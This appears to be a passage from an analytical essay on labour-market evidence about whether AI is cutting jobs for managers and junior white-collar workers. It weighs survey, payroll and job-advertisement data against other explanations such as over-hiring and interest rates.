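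Growth has stalled in the household survey, which picks up changes sooner. *Employed full time* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED database, shows the number of full-time salaried managers rising by nearly 3 per cent a year on average from 2012 to 2023. The number then fell by 1.4 per cent in 2024 and barely recovered in 2025. Had the earlier trend continued, there would have been about 16.7 million in 2025, over a million more than there were. Firms as a whole may have stopped adding managers without reducing the total, although hiring of all kinds slowed in these years.

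Losing a management job has also become slightly more common, or finding another has become harder. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026), 31.088 million people worked in management, business and financial occupations in both March 2025 and March 2026. Over that year, the number of unemployed people from these occupations rose from 717,000 to 814,000, and their unemployment rate rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The rate for all workers rose from 4.2 to 4.3 per cent. The Bureau's figures for October 2026 show that this wider group made up 19.5 per cent of the 164.2 million people in work, or about 32 million. There is no figure for October 2025 to compare because of the government shutdown that autumn.

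Computer and information systems managers are the clearest exception to the growth. Their full-time number rose from 675,000 in 2021 to 781,000 in 2023, then fell by 19 per cent to 636,000 in 2025, according to FRED. Their job is among the most exposed to AI, but it also grew quickly in the technology industry's hiring boom. The end of the boom could explain a return to 675,000 but not the further drop, though a survey of households can easily misjudge so small an occupation by several per cent.

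Some of the growth in the other rows probably comes from changes in job titles. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go* summarises a Washington Post analysis of decades of census data, which found that white-collar managers kept increasing in number while foremen and team leads declined from about 2000. Economists attribute this partly to employers renaming supervisors as managers, often without changing their pay or duties. Most supervisors fall outside the official management group, so renaming one can add a manager to the count.

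### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may have reduced employment concerns workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much a language model could help with the work and divided them into five groups.

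Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent.

Older workers show no similar pattern. A slightly different comparison, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, gave the following gap in employment growth.

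| Age | Growth in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points |

Only the figure for the youngest group is clearly different from zero. Most managers are in the older groups, so this is indirect evidence that AI had not yet reduced managers' employment. But the researchers did not separate managers from other experienced staff.

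The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. The rates at which people quit or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, and found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks. It held up or rose where users mostly asked for help with their own work.

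The researchers present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap for the youngest workers at 17.8 points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9.1 points, and adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. The graduate adjustment may remove part of AI's effect along with any other trouble that graduates face, because language models are best at the kind of work graduates do. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. National surveys show a smaller gap than the data from ADP's clients, who are larger than the average employer.

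Job advertisements in software show a similar pattern. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for junior developers fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to those for senior developers, a larger gap than in related technical occupations.

### Firms that adopted AI

If AI explains the shortfall, one would expect it to be larger at firms that use AI. Two careful studies disagree about this.

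Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. By March 2025, 3.7 per cent of firms had done so, and they employed about 16 per cent of the people in the data. Junior employment at adopters followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9 per cent relative to them within six quarters. Senior employment, which here includes experienced specialists as well as managers, kept growing as before. Slower hiring explains most of the fall in junior employment, and adopters' advertisements for juniors increasingly omitted tasks that AI does well.

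Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting and customer support, none of them managerial. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They too found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, even where employers also supplied the software and training. For workers who used chatbots, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction on earnings or hours.

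The American and Danish findings may disagree because the studies define an adopter differently. An employer that hires a specialist to rebuild its work around AI has gone much further than one that tells staff they may use a chatbot, and by late 2024 most Danish employers in these occupations had some chatbot initiative. Timing does not explain the disagreement, since the American decline had appeared by the middle of 2024 and the Danish records run to the end of that year. Hosseini and Lichtinger thought the American decline had started surprisingly early for software to have taken over the work, and they suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If so, comparing adopters with other firms would miss part of the effect, because a firm can act on that expectation without having adopted anything. If the expectation was wrong, the junior jobs may come back.

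American evidence on adoption by sector is also weak. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports one statistically significant link between AI adoption and job losses within occupations, for 2022 to 2025. A link of similar size, though not significant, appears in data for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI. The 2022 to 2025 link reverses when the calculation includes other software.

### Juniors or managers

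According to these records, juniors have lost more work than managers so far. Managers can still lose work later as a result, because a firm with fewer juniors needs fewer team leaders, as in the example of the warehouse company with half its front line.

Something like this may already be happening in customer service. American employers had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year before, a fall of 4.8 per cent, according to the Daily Herald. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in the 18 occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by only 0.2 per cent over the year, while all employment rose by 0.8 per cent. The fall across the 18 occupations was small because the number of medical secretaries, who are in this group, is growing fast.

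There is little evidence on managers alone. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 public firms that cut management layers after they adopted AI. This fits the models of flatter hierarchies, but a firm can remove a layer and give most of the people in it other management jobs. A desire to cut costs may also lead firms both to buy AI and to remove layers.

### Who reports to whom

Gusto, an American payroll company, can count managers without relying on job titles, because its clients record who approves each employee's expenses and overtime. Terrazas (2025), in *The Manager Mass Exodus*, followed 8,500 firms with between two and 500 employees from January 2019 to September 2024. Over that period, the number of workers without direct reports for every manager rose from just over three to nearly six. A firm of 40 people would have about nine managers at the earlier ratio and about six at the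 later one.

By late 2024 these firms' hiring rate was 40 per cent below its January 2022 level for managers and 11 per cent below it for other staff. Layoffs also rose much more among managers than among other staff. Managers over 55 were resigning about 50 per cent more often than in 2022, and Terrazas thinks some firms did not replace them.

Terrazas attributes the increase in workers per manager to inflation and high interest rates, which made firms watch their costs from early 2023, and does not mention AI. The pattern across industries supports him. The number of workers per manager rose most in fields such as transport, warehousing, education and health, and by less than one in information and professional services, where generative AI is most useful. Part of the increase also came before ChatGPT. The report's text measures the doubling from 2019 to 2024, although one heading dates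 it to 2022–2024. From 2022, the ratio rose by 24 per cent in the smallest firms and 44 per cent in the largest. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) used the same figures to suggest that AI might be speeding up the trend, but they contain no evidence of that.

The share of staff at Gusto's client firms who manage somebody fell by 34 per cent, while the official number of managers grew. Both figures can be right, because they cover different firms and define managers differently. Gusto's clients are small firms, and more than a third of them have fewer than ten employees. Gusto counts shift supervisors as managers, while the official surveys mostly don't. It also excludes "managers" with no reports, whom the official surveys may include. The number of people with a manager's title could therefore be rising while the number who direct others is falling. If so, Gusto's measure is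 closer to the meaning of "manager" used here, but it covers too few kinds of firm to establish the national trend.

Gallup's polling covers firms of all sizes. Harter's *Span of Control* reports that the average number of people reporting to a manager has risen by nearly half since 2013, and rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. The median stayed at five or six, so a typical manager's team did not grow. Most of the latest increase came from a rise of two percentage points in the share of teams with 25 or more people. For example, replacing two teams of six in every hundred with teams of 45 would raise the average by about 0.8, two-thirds of the increase.

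### Job advertisements

The most quoted figure about middle managers comes from Revelio Labs, which collects job advertisements and online profiles. Slashdot's *Middle Manager Hiring Has Plunged* summarises a Business Insider report from late 2024 that advertisements for middle managers in October were 42 per cent below their April 2022 peak. Quartz gives the same figure for late 2025. The number may not have changed in a year, but more likely somebody repeated it with a new date.

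The government's monthly count of all job openings also fell over the same period, from nearly 12 million in April 2022 to a little under 8 million in October 2024, or by about 35 per cent, and was much the same a year later. If advertisements for middle managers had fallen by the same proportion, 65 of every 100 would remain, but Revelio found only 58. The decline particular to middle managers is therefore about 11 per cent (58 / 65 = 0.89). The comparison is rough because openings and advertisements are different things, but the 42 per cent fall in advertisements for middle managers mostly reflects a general slump in hiring after an exceptional spring in 2022.

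More recent advertisements favour experience. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site, found that in May 2026 advertisements for senior jobs were up 14.7 per cent on a year earlier, while those for entry-level jobs were down 7.5 per cent. Senior jobs make up about 14 per cent of advertisements and entry-level jobs 46 per cent, so the number of entry-level advertisements fell by about two for each senior one added. Mid-level advertisements had fallen by 6.7 per cent since January 2025, slightly more than entry-level ones. These categories describe experience, so a senior programmer who manages nobody counts as senior, and a newly promoted team leader may count as mid-level.

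Revelio Labs' data for 2026 also show that employers have cut junior hiring most sharply, according to Learning News' *External job moves slow as hiring thresholds rise*. The company reports that over 36 per cent of advertisements now ask for leadership skills, up since the start of 2025. Employers may want people who can coordinate work without being managers. But the share would also rise if employers posted fewer entry-level jobs, which seldom ask for leadership.

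### Announcements and forecasts

Large companies including Meta, Citigroup, UPS and Amazon have announced flatter structures since 2022. Middle managers made up 32 per cent of layoffs in 2023, up from 20 per cent in 2019, according to Live Data Technologies figures quoted by Slashdot. In a 2025 survey of about 15,000 workers by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41 per cent said their employer had cut layers of management, though the workers were in no position to know how many managers had gone or why.

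Amazon shows how hard it is to tell why a company cuts jobs. In September 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each division to raise the number of staff per manager by at least 15 per cent within about six months, which means 13 per cent fewer managers if the number of other staff stays the same. In June 2025 he wrote that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. That October Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs of all kinds, and AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility* treats the announcement as a prime example of AI removing coordination work. But when investors asked Jassy about the cuts a few days later, he said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and blamed a culture with too many layers.

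Large employers moved in different directions. Bloomberg Law's *Small, Midsize Businesses Hollow Out Middle Management* (2025) reports that Starbucks decided in June 2025 to add at least one full-time assistant manager to every American café it operates.

In October 2024 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle-management positions. If those organisations employed a fifth of all middle managers, the cuts would have removed more than 10 per cent of the country's total. Other organisations would have had to increase theirs by more than 12.5 per cent to make up the loss. Instead, the household survey's count of managers rose to 21.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. Slack-Jorgensen (2025) had noted in the spring of 2025, in *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed*,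 that middle managers were still a growing share of the labour force.

Gartner's forecast was almost certainly wrong, although it cannot be checked exactly, because nobody has counted the organisations that fit its description and "middle manager" is not an official category. Even Gusto's clients cut only about 14 per cent of their managerial jobs, mostly before the forecast and without any sign that AI was the reason. Amazon, one of the companies most determined to cut layers of management, had asked for a cut about a quarter as deep as the one Gartner expected from a fifth of all organisations.

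### Did AI cause the cuts?

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math". That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

This count could be too high, because chief executives sound more forward-looking to investors when they say AI made a cut possible than when they admit to having hired too many people. It could also be too low, because companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid a quarrel with their staff, and because the count leaves out reduced hiring, which accounts for most of the junior shortfall.

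Factors other than AI could also explain the cuts to middle management. *Middle Managers Are Getting Laid Off* reports that some firms told a Harris Poll survey they had laid off middle managers to correct pandemic over-hiring, while others wanted faster workflows or were under economic pressure. The dates favour these explanations for the first wave of cuts, because advertisements for middle managers peaked in April 2022, a month after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and seven months before ChatGPT was released.

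The decline in white-collar employment as a whole is harder to explain. Employment in finance, information, and professional and business services peaked in April 2023 and has fallen by 2 per cent since, while employment in all other sectors grew by 3.7 per cent, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). These sectors had usually added jobs outside recessions. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) adds that their output kept growing, and that the job losses began long before recent advances in AI. Output could have grown while employment fell because of AI, or because firms hired more people than they needed in 2021 and then let some go. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists over-hiring, streamlining and automation together but does not estimate how much each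 contributed to the losses.

Interest rates are a poor explanation for the junior shortfall. The shortfall widened through the middle of 2026, long after rates had peaked, and it hardly changes when researchers control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether junior jobs at AI-adopting firms respond unusually strongly to surprise changes in monetary policy, and found no sign that they do.

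The evidence that AI caused job cuts is much weaker for managers. If AI had driven the cuts, they should have been deepest in office industries, but Gusto's clients cut managers most in other industries. The number of financial managers grew while the number of computer managers fell, though both groups do a lot of the reporting and analysis that language models are good at. Over-hiring in technology explains that contrast better than AI does.

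AI might have caused cuts in two ways without doing any of the managers' work. Firms may have cut jobs in anticipation of AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect they did with juniors. They may also have cut payroll to pay for computing, moving money from wages to equipment as in Marx's carpet factory. An employer could do either without showing that the software could replace anyone, and neither would show up in the data on how staff use AI.

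The evidence on managers is also dated. Gusto's records stop in September 2024, when METR's time horizon for public models was still under an hour; it is now as much as 27 hours. The absence of an AI effect in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about 2026, for which the only large counts of managers come from the household survey, where job titles are uncertain.

### The managers who remain

Managers who kept their jobs have mostly done well in pay. At Gusto's clients, the average manager's pay rose by 38 per cent between 2019 and 2024, faster than prices, while the average age gap between managers and the people reporting to them widened from four years to six. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model predicts higher pay for managers who lead larger teams. But if firms dismissed their younger, lower-paid managers, the average would have risen without anyone getting a raise, and Terrazas found that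 managers aged 34 to 44 suffered most of the layoffs.

Harter reports that more managers than a few years ago say they are burnt out, stressed or looking for another job. Nearly all managers also have work of their own to do, which takes up a median of 40 per cent of their time. Those who spend more than that on it are less engaged, meaning less involved in and enthusiastic about their work, and their engagement falls further the more people they manage. Fortune (2026) argues that coaching is the first thing to suffer when a boss has twelve people instead of six, and that the youngest staff lose most by it. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured effect, and it concerns the same age group that firms have stopped hiring.

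The arithmetic of a manager's week supports the worry. A manager who spends 40 per cent of a 40-hour week on her own work has 24 hours left for other people, which is four hours each for six direct reports or two hours each for twelve. If each person needs 2 hours 24 minutes a week, as Farach assumed in his illustration, she can manage at most ten people, compared with 16 for a manager with no other work.

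Two hours may be enough, depending on how she uses them. Gallup found that about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, compared with one in four of those who did not, whatever the size of the team. The feedback may not have caused all of the difference, because engaged employees may be more likely to call a conversation meaningful. Harter thinks 15 to 30 minutes a person is enough, which for twelve people would take three to six hours a week. A manager could find that time more easily if software wrote her reports, provided her employer did not use the hours saved to give her more people to manage.
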